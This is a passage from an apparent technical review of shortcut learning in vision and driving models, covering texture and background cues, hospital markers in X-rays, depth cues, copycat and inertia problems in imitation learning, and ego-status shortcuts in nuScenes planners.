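The new result does not overturn the earlier one, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how the images were altered. They warped images instead of shuffling them, and they used a Gaussian blur, which softens edges as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that such a blur preserved about 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for their edge-preserving filter. Some of the accuracy the CNNs lost under blurring may therefore reflect lost shape information.

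Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the correct shape for 4% of the images and the correct texture for 21%. People often disagreed about what the textures were. The scoring hides this, because a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right receives the same shape score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Kim and colleagues made new images that each show either a clean shape or a clean texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new ones.

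The two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things. A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still need shape to classify ordinary pictures. There is strong evidence that training data and methods change how much CNNs rely on each cue, and only weak evidence that CNNs have a fixed texture bias. Burgert and colleagues found that reliance also varied with the task, with networks relying more on texture for satellite and aerial images and more on colour for medical images. ImageNet results are therefore a poor guide to which cues a driving network uses.

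In vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, the wording of the question also influences the answer. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that neutral questions about cue-conflict images often got much the same answers as questions that asked for the shape. Asking for the texture shifted the answers only partly. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) found that the visual biases of such models vary widely in direction and strength, and often differ from those of human vision.

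### Backgrounds

Wildlife researchers use camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. All the pictures from one trap share a background, so a classifier can learn which animals go with which background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and 41.04% on pictures from nine new sites in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

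Differences other than background also raised the error rate at new sites. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rate still more than doubled, from 8.14% at familiar sites to 19.56% at new ones. A box contains some background, but the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Their evidence about cows on a beach is two photographs on which a commercial recognition service failed.

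The pasted bird photographs described earlier isolate the background better. They come from Waterbirds, the standard dataset for this kind of shortcut, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 classified all the training images correctly and scored 97.3% on test images with the same mix, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

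The rarest group, like the blond men in the celebrity photographs, is too small to affect the average much. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, as one would expect if networks learn the easy cue first.

Waterbirds is small and artificial, and some of its labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested a version with corrected labels. When it also changed which species appeared in the rare group, most of the existing remedies it tested lost accuracy on that group. A good worst-group score on Waterbirds can therefore depend on which species are in the test.

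Larger and more varied training data has not eliminated the problem. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, yet *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that the model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same effect in unedited photographs. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 pictures of 45 kinds of animal, labelled by background. For each animal they took the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst, and kept the animal if the two accuracies differed by more than five points. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. They then tested other models on the same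 photographs:

| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, used to select the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Small CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Larger CLIP, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| Larger CLIP, strictly filtered data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

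Larger models and models trained on better-filtered data tended to have smaller drops, while more data alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP models. However, they chose the photographs for being hard for a CLIP model, which weakens that comparison. Earlier tests had the opposite bias because they used pictures chosen for being hard for ImageNet models, which made CLIP look unusually robust.

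The background does not explain all of the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal. For two of the stronger CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points remained between the easy and hard groups. Animals in unusual places may also be in unusual poses, or farther from the camera.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, sorted a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal by cause. They masked groups of similar patches in each image, measured how much the image's match with the predicted label fell, and checked whether the influential patches lay on the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but background reliance explained only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors. By those figures, the background accounts for little more than one point of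 the 14.5-point gap. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah, was far more common. The estimate depends on maps of influential regions, which are limited evidence of what a model uses.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested the effect of backgrounds directly. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, but it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may also have altered the objects slightly, and many of the settings were stranger than anything in CounterAnimal. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP does rely on backgrounds, though very unevenly, and that a drop in accuracy on natural photographs is a poor measure of this reliance.

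### Companion objects and expected facts

When two objects often appear together, a model can use one as a shortcut for recognizing the other, much as it can use a background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that the presence of a can changed one CLIP model's accuracy on can openers by 45.2 points, and that the model confused can openers with letter openers. The presence of a baby changed accuracy on babies' dummies by 62.1 points, but the presence of a pencil changed accuracy on pencil sharpeners by only 8.4 points. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failure cases, including spurious visual cues, ambiguous words such as "crane", and text in the image. Larger versions of CLIP did better.

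*Escaping the SpuriVerse* studied shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as calling the weather rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun. To test each explanation, the researchers generated images with and without the cue. They kept 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

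On the original pictures in these cases, all 15 models tested scored 37.9% or lower, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% because its errors were used for the initial selection of cases, but the other models also did badly even though their errors were not used. In a separate run, warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%.

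Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but tests from 2026 find a related weakness. A model that recognises an animal can answer "how many legs?" without counting. *CounterCount* (2026) pairs normal pictures with edited ones that show an unusual number. Accuracy across 16 vision-language models fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people were almost perfect. Most wrong answers gave the usual number. Directing the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture moved the answers towards the correct count, so the information was present but had too little influence. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same pattern of errors across several domains, with counting and fashion among the hardest.

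The recognised object is the spurious cue in these cases, since it predicts the answer in almost every real photograph.

### Marks of where an X-ray came from

Medical images contain cues that have nothing to do with the patient's body. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left and right.

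The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia images but only about one in five of the others, so a rule that ranked images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. Because disease rates differed so much between the training hospitals, the network could predict pneumonia much better by learning to identify the hospital. The lower score at Indiana may also have other causes, such as different patients or labelling.

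The shortage of data early in the COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so every difference between the collections became a cue for the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that networks trained this way did well on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on images from elsewhere. It also found that the networks used text markers and the patient's position as well as the lungs.

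*RoentMod* (2025) edits X-rays instead of comparing hospitals. Its image generator adds a described disease to an existing chest X-ray and leaves unrelated anatomy in place. Tests with these edited images showed that models for detecting several diseases used any abnormality as a shortcut, so signs of one disease counted as evidence for another. Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays removed this shortcut and improved performance on new data.

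The remedy introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. Because each generated image contained only one disease, the retrained model learned to treat one disease as slight evidence against others. Edited images can also contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to notice, which makes it harder to be sure what changed the model's output.

### Distance from height in the image

A depth network estimates the distance to every point in a camera image. A single image contains at least two cues to an obstacle's distance. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels. If the camera is at height H above a flat road, and the obstacle meets the road d pixels below the horizon, then

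distance = f × H / d

If instead the obstacle's real height h is known and it is s pixels tall in the image, then

distance = f × h / s

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cut-out cars into street scenes and changed their position and size separately to find which cue the MonoDepth network used to estimate depth. The network used the vertical position of known obstacles and ignored their apparent size.

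Vertical position is a good cue to distance as long as the camera stays level. Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels and the camera is 1.65 metres above the road. An obstacle 20 metres away then meets the road about 59 pixels below the horizon. If the car brakes and its nose dips by one degree, the obstacle moves up in the image by about 13 pixels. A network that ignored the tilt would place it about 25 metres away, and would place an obstacle at 40 metres about 69 metres away. The obstacle's apparent size would hardly change. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth corrected only partially for changes in the camera's tilt, so its errors would be smaller than these but in the same direction.

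The cue also allowed MonoDepth to estimate the distance to kinds of object that were absent from its training data, but only if the object had a strong edge where it touched the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon studied one network and left open whether others behave the same way. Their result still shows that a shortcut can be sound geometry that depends on an unstated condition. Test images from the same car, with the same camera mounting, would rarely break that condition.

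### Steering by the target point

Some shortcuts in driving models come from inputs other than the camera. Many models trained and tested in the CARLA simulator receive a target point, a location further along the planned route that shows which way to go. These points lie in the correct lane, so they also give the model information about lane position.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that nearly all the leading models on CARLA depended on steering towards the next target point to return to their lane. A model that learns by imitating good driving has few examples of recovering from an error, but steering towards the point brings the car back without any need to recognise the lane in the camera image. If the point lies beyond a bend, however, steering directly towards it makes the car cut the corner. Models can also use the car's own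 speed and recent path in place of visual information.

Jaeger and colleagues found a second hidden dependence in how the models slow down. The models encode speed in the spacing of the future positions they predict. If a model gives equal weight to stopping and to continuing at 8 metres per second, the average is 4 metres per second, so the car slows down when the situation is ambiguous. This apparent caution results from averaging, and the compromise speed may suit neither situation.

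They built an alternative model, TF++, that handled both problems more directly and scored 11 points higher than the best earlier model on Longest6, a CARLA benchmark. The gain supports their diagnosis, although it does not separate the effects of the individual changes. Following the target point had contributed to earlier progress, which shows why a shortcut can persist in a research field for years.

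### Unfamiliar obstacles

The standard CARLA tests use the same objects and situations that appear in training. *Fail2Drive* (2026) adds new ones, including animals that cross the street, parked vehicles in unexpected positions and obstacles whose appearance is absent from the training data. It is a closed-loop test, meaning that the model's driving actions affect what happens next.

The test consists of 200 short routes in 100 matched pairs. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, explains that both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and driving task. One contains a standard situation and the other a changed version. For any score, the effect of the change is

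100 × (score on changed routes − score on standard routes) / score on standard routes

If a model completed 80% of the standard routes and 60% of the changed ones, the result would be −25%. Pairing the routes makes this stronger evidence than comparing two unrelated sets of roads.

*Fail2Drive* tested seven recent models and found consistent failures. TF++ ignored information from its LiDAR, and some failures involved collisions with obstacles blocking the car's path. None of the models had learned a general internal representation of an obstacle. The LiDAR result is especially relevant to sensor fusion because a solid object reflects laser pulses whether or not its appearance is familiar, so the LiDAR could in principle have made up for a failure of the camera branch.

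Only some of the 17 types of situation test for shortcuts. One group changes only the appearance of things that should not affect driving, and a model that fails there has relied on a spurious cue. Another group requires new behaviour, such as stopping at a completely blocked road. A model may fail there because it was never trained to stop in that situation, which is a gap in training rather than a shortcut. Failures to avoid unfamiliar objects fall between the two. They suggest that the model learned what particular obstacles look like instead of learning to detect anything that occupies the road.

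### Evidence from road incidents

The official findings on four well-documented crashes do not attribute any of them to a learned shortcut. A shortcut might explain errors in two of the crashes, while the records of the other two point mainly to design decisions.

The clearest example of design decisions contributing to a failure is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. The system was also not designed to account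 for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The developers chose to discard the history and omit the provision. The unstable classification may have been a learned error, and people pushing bicycles across a dark road are probably rare in training data. But the NTSB did not identify a visual cue that caused the instability. It listed the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone.

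In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash gives no evidence about what a network had learned, because the NTSB found in 2017 that the system was not designed to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path. Tesla's account at the time had suggested a visual failure, since it said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky.

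A March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, is a better candidate for shortcut learning. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the area between a motorway and an exit, and hit a barrier. The NTSB's 2020 report attributed the steering to limitations in the vision software's ability to keep to the correct lane. A network that followed the most prominent painted line could make this error, since that rule works on most roads, but the report does not establish that this happened.

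The fourth case comes from a recall that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator in 2024. In December 2023, two of its driverless cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck were oriented differently. Vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they face, so a predictor could easily learn to depend on orientation. Engineers could also have written the same assumption into the software, and Waymo's explanation is consistent with either.

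To trace a crash to a shortcut, investigators would still have to replay the recorded sensor data through the same software, changing only the suspected cue, and see whether the car acted differently. They would also have to show that the cue had accompanied the correct answer in the training data. None of the four records describes such a test.

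## How driving policies learn to copy their own past motion

A driving model can also learn to use the car's recent motion as a shortcut. A car that is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a model that receives the car's recent motion as input can often predict the driver's next action without using any information about the road.

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Developers record an expert, either a human driver or a program that reads a simulator's internal data. They then train a policy, a rule that converts sensor inputs into driving actions, to reproduce the expert's action at each moment. A single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving, so developers often add history to the inputs, such as ego state or several earlier images.

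### A rule that is right on 99% of frames

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, taken at ten per second, and the driver starts or stops braking ten times. The rule "repeat the last action" is right on 990 frames, or 99%. It is wrong on the ten frames when braking must begin or end.

A second rule is based on the view of the road and is wrong on a random 2% of frames. It gets nearly all of the changes right but scores only 98% overall, so training favors the copying rule. Recording the same drive at 20 frames per second would raise the copying rule's score to 99.5%, because there would be twice as many frames but still only ten changes.

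Tests on held-out recordings hide the fault in copying the previous action, because in a recording that action is always the human's. When a light turns green and the human releases the brake, the copying rule is wrong for one frame, then copies the human's new action and is right again. Once the model is driving, the previous action is its own. If it is braking at a red light, it keeps braking even after the light turns green. A rule based on the light itself would make occasional errors but would usually correct them a tenth of a second later.

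Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this comparison into a condition. Let ε be the share of frames on which past actions do not predict the expert's action, and count each of those frames as an error of 1. Training prefers copying to the policy that drives best if

training error of the best-driving policy > ε

In the example, 0.02 is greater than 0.01. Copying becomes more attractive when changes are rarer or the scene is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is incomplete, because another policy might drive well and have a lower training error than copying.

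Simulated driving data is smooth enough for copying to work well. In CARLA100, a dataset of 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, report that the squared change in these controls from one frame to the next was below 0.001 on 68.8% of frames and 0.1 or more on only 9.0%.

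### Causal confusion

Copying past motion is one form of a wider problem, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks have low training error, but only the second drives well. The extra information makes the first network drive worse because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

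The brake light is a hypothetical case, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with or without the expert's previous action as an input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never played as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations better than the other networks did, but scored lower when they played.

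De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results that Wang and others obtained in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies saw overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions while driving | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions while driving | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

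The policy that scored better on recordings drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, but the driving results vary widely, and the comparison does not show which action the policy was copying, if any.

### The inertia problem

Researchers have observed driving policies in simulation that stop the car and never restart it. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stayed still on the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

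They tested it on NoCrash, a set of CARLA routes that the car must finish within a time limit and without a collision. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. A breakdown of results on roads without traffic shows where extra data did the most harm:

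| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

Timeouts also include cars that were slow or lost, so they measure inertia only roughly. The increase to 42% does not seem to come from stopping at more red lights, since the policy trained on 100 hours ran 78% of them in those conditions, compared with 64% for the other policy. All the training data came from one town. Codevilla and colleagues argue that ordinary driving accumulates faster than varied driving, so a larger dataset can strengthen the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

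Results also depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one failed by hitting other vehicles and the other by stopping too often. However, inertia also increased with more data in a separate comparison that averaged four training runs. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced inertia but did not eliminate it.

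A policy with a low inertia rate can still drive badly, because using more throttle can keep it from getting stuck but makes collisions more likely. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami et al., 2021) therefore adds the inertia and collision rates together, counting a car as stuck after 15 seconds at almost zero speed.

### The copycat problem

A policy can copy past actions even without being given a record of them. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the "copycat problem" when the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily infer past actions from its inputs. Two consecutive images are often enough, because the difference between them shows how the car moved.

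Wen and colleagues tested policies trained to imitate experts on six simulated robots, including a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a cheetah. The policies received joint positions from the current and previous moments but no velocities. To measure repetition, the researchers trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its last nine. The prediction error was lower for the imitators than for the experts in all six tasks, by a factor of about 3 for the cheetah and 38 for the humanoid, which showed that the imitators were more repetitive than the experts. Some cheetahs never started to move.

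History still helped in five of the six tasks. The cheetah's average reward rose from −38 with one set of joint positions to 820 with two, while the expert's was 1,336. A policy can therefore have a copycat problem even when adding history improves its performance, because it may still fall well short of what the extra information allows.

In the 2021 experiments, Wen and colleagues found both effects in driving. They trained policies on one image or on the current image and six earlier ones, then measured success on NoCrash routes with dense traffic:

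| Other input | One image | Seven images |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| No speed | 9.2% | 25.7% |

A policy without a speed reading needs earlier images to know how fast it is going. When the policy does receive its speed, the earlier images add little that these routes require, and they make the previous action easier to recover. The result in the first row is less certain than the result in the second, because its success rate with one image had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The pattern of errors also supports this explanation. When both policies received the speed, the one with seven images predicted the expert's action better on most frames but worse on the frames where the action changed.

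Chuang and colleagues tested for copying more directly by altering the history while keeping the current image. They selected recorded moments when the car was moving and a policy given seven images, but no speed reading, chose to keep going. They then replaced the six earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, although by their account nothing in those scenes required a stop. Freezing the images also hides the motion of other vehicles, so some of the switches may have come from misreading traffic.

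### The covariate-shift account

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures come from covariate shift, a change in the inputs a policy receives between training and use, rather than from confusion about causes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in imitation learning, the policy's own actions cause this shift by taking it into situations that the expert rarely or never visited. If a car brakes by mistake at a yellow light, the braking becomes part of the input to its next decision. The expert's recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a mistake, so the car continues to brake.

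Small errors can therefore accumulate quickly. If a policy makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, the known worst-case bounds on its total cost above the expert's are

T² × ε for behaviour cloning
T × ε if an expert also labels the situations the policy reaches

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is 10 mistakes and the second is 0.1. These are worst-case limits, and many cloned policies do much better.

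De Haan and colleagues' causal account treats the previous state and action as a confounder, because they influence both the current state and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues object that the policy in those experiments had access to all the relevant variables. Behaviour cloning would then recover the expert's rule, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that rule. In the 1,000-frame example, copying still makes ten errors and the driver's actual rule makes none, so a learner that could find the driver's rule would fit the data better with it than by copying. On this view, copying results from too little data or too limited a model.

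To support this, they cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. The cloned policies nearly always performed within the expert's margin of error. On the walker task, for example, the cloned policy scored 5,349 and the expert scored 5,496. They also report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results in experiments where de Haan and colleagues had found cloning to be weak. This is good evidence that some reported failures came from poor training. It is weaker evidence about driving, where the camera misses much of what determines the right action.

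Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, the network can represent the expert's rule, and more data is enough. In the hard case, the network cannot represent the rule and the expert never visits some of the situations the policy will reach, so the policy needs further help from an expert. In the intermediate case, the network is imperfect, but the expert has visited every relevant situation at least occasionally. Developers can then use a simulator to find which situations the policy reaches and give the matching demonstrations more weight. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are intermediate.

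They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show why for disturbances that neither the expert nor the policy observes. If each recorded action is the expert's intended action plus a disturbance, cloning from history learns

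expected intended action, given the history + expected disturbance, given the history

Suppose a crosswind affects the recorded steering for several seconds. The car's recent path reflects the wind, so the second term is not zero, and the policy learns to reproduce the wind's effect as though the driver had intended it. More recordings make the estimate of this sum more precise but do not remove the second term.

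### What would tell the two accounts apart

In both accounts, policies come to rely on past actions, but the accounts differ on whether that reliance would survive ideal data. A simulator could test this. The program that drove for CARLA100 had the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, including those the camera could not see. Experimenters could train one policy on camera images and another on all the information the program had, with enough recordings to cover the situations each policy reaches. If copying disappeared in both policies, the cause would be missing coverage, as in the covariate-shift account. If it disappeared only in the second, the likely cause would be hidden information. If it remained in both, the likely cause would be the tendency of training to favor easy cues.

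Existing experiments only partly show whether covariate shift is the main problem. If it is, DAgger should help greatly, because in this method an expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches. In the robot experiments of Wen and colleagues, 1,000 labels raised the walker's reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. The gains in driving were smaller. In the 2021 experiments, 120,000 labels raised the success rate from 33.0% to 35.2% when the policy received its speed. Chuang and colleagues withheld the speed and used 150,000 labels, which raised the success rate in dense traffic from 34.1% to 42.7%.

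These results fit either account. Labels from the policy's own mistakes cover new situations, but they also include cases where the previous action was wrong, which weakens the correlation between previous and current actions that copying depends on. The small gains in driving could mean that covariate shift was a minor problem or that there were too few labels.

The frozen-image test gives better evidence of the order of events. In recorded frames, which the policy's own driving could not affect, 40.88% of decisions changed. The policy therefore relied on history before any feedback began. Feedback explains why an error that lasts one frame in a recording can leave a car stuck at a junction. For the driving policies tested so far, the two accounts seem to describe successive stages of the same failure.

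### When copying is the exact solution

Copying the last action is only an approximation to the expert's behaviour, so better data can in principle expose it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case from robot manipulation in which copying is part of the exact solution. A large pretrained model, the base model, proposes an action, and a small network adds a correction. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The small network learns from the difference:

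label = operator's action − base model's action

Suppose the base model proposes moving the gripper 7 millimetres and the operator moves it 10, so the small network's training label is the difference, 3. If the network receives the proposal as an input, it can learn to output 10 minus the proposal. Adding this correction to the proposal then moves the gripper 10 millimetres, whatever the base model proposes.

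Guo and colleagues prove that this is general. The correction's error is

correction − label = (base action + correction) − operator's action

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator directly. Adding or subtracting the base action turns any solution to one problem into a solution to the other. This holds for every training set and for any loss that depends on this difference, so more data cannot remove the cancellation. The small network has to learn the operator's whole action from a few takeovers, in the situations where the much larger model has failed.

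They tested the effect in a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a correction network that did not receive the proposed action raised success to 95.0%. When the network did receive the action, success fell to 40.0%, and the robot often hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. The drop from 57.5% to 40.0% is only weak evidence that this second network made the base model worse, because there were few trials and the pads that did land covered more of the target on average than the base model's did. The difference between 95.0% and 40.0% is much larger.

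The proof shows only that the correction network has the same best solution as behaviour cloning, which is to output the operator's action. With enough takeovers and a large enough network, the robot could still perform well, though the base model would contribute nothing. The proof also assumes that the network can represent any function of its inputs. Leaving out the proposed action may help partly because a small network cannot reconstruct that action from the images.

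Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from inertia and copycat problems, where the misleading input is only correlated with the label. A car's speed or last action is not normally a term in the label, so their proof does not apply to an ordinary cloned driving policy. It would apply to a network that learned to correct a driving planner from a safety driver's interventions, if the network received the planner's proposed action as input and learned from the difference between that action and the driver's.

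## How much current driving models use what their cameras see

Many published driving models receive the car's speed and recent path along with the camera images, so they too could plan mainly from past motion. Researchers measure how much these models use the images by removing or altering one input and recording how the planned path changes.

### The nuScenes results

The issue became prominent through nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers compared planners on it using open-loop evaluation, which scores a planned path against the path the human driver took, without letting the plan affect what happens next. The usual measures were the average distance between the two paths over the next three seconds, called path error, and the share of planned paths that ran into another road user.

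Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network without images or LiDAR in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). Its input was 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings in four past frames, its speed, its acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras as well as data on the car's own motion. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference came to only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

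The command revealed part of the answer because it was based on the human driver's recorded future movement. It was "turn left" if the driver moved more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds. Without the command, the small network's error was 0.35 metres, still slightly below VAD's. Zhai and colleagues called their network a toy that could not drive a real car.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, kept the command but left out the past path, because the human driver produced that path in the recordings. Their version also had an error of 0.35 metres. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than that of two leading planners using cameras but no ego state (1.03 metres for UniAD and 1.25 for VAD). With ego state, UniAD's error fell to 0.46 metres and VAD's to 0.37.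 Straight driving made up 73.9% of the dataset.

They then altered the inputs of a trained VAD model:

| Input | Path error | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

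Blank images disabled VAD's object detection completely but added only 9 centimetres to its path error. A good planner would also respond strongly to speed, since halving it from 5 metres per second shortens the distance a car covers in three seconds by 7.5 metres. The small response to blank images is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the large response to speed, although it partly reflects the roads, because a planner without images makes little error by driving straight on where the human did.

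The images mattered more on other measures. Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure in the last column because path error and collision rate barely penalise leaving the road. With blank images, VAD crossed the edge about 50% more often. The network without images crossed it on 2.93% of samples, more than VAD or UniAD (1.59%). In a camera-only planner, extra training on road maps reduced collisions in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised them on straight stretches from 0.40% to 0.91%. Because turns were rare, the overall collision rate rose. The road-edge measure also has a weakness, since VAD scored best on it when given a speed reading of zero, which made it plan almost no movement.

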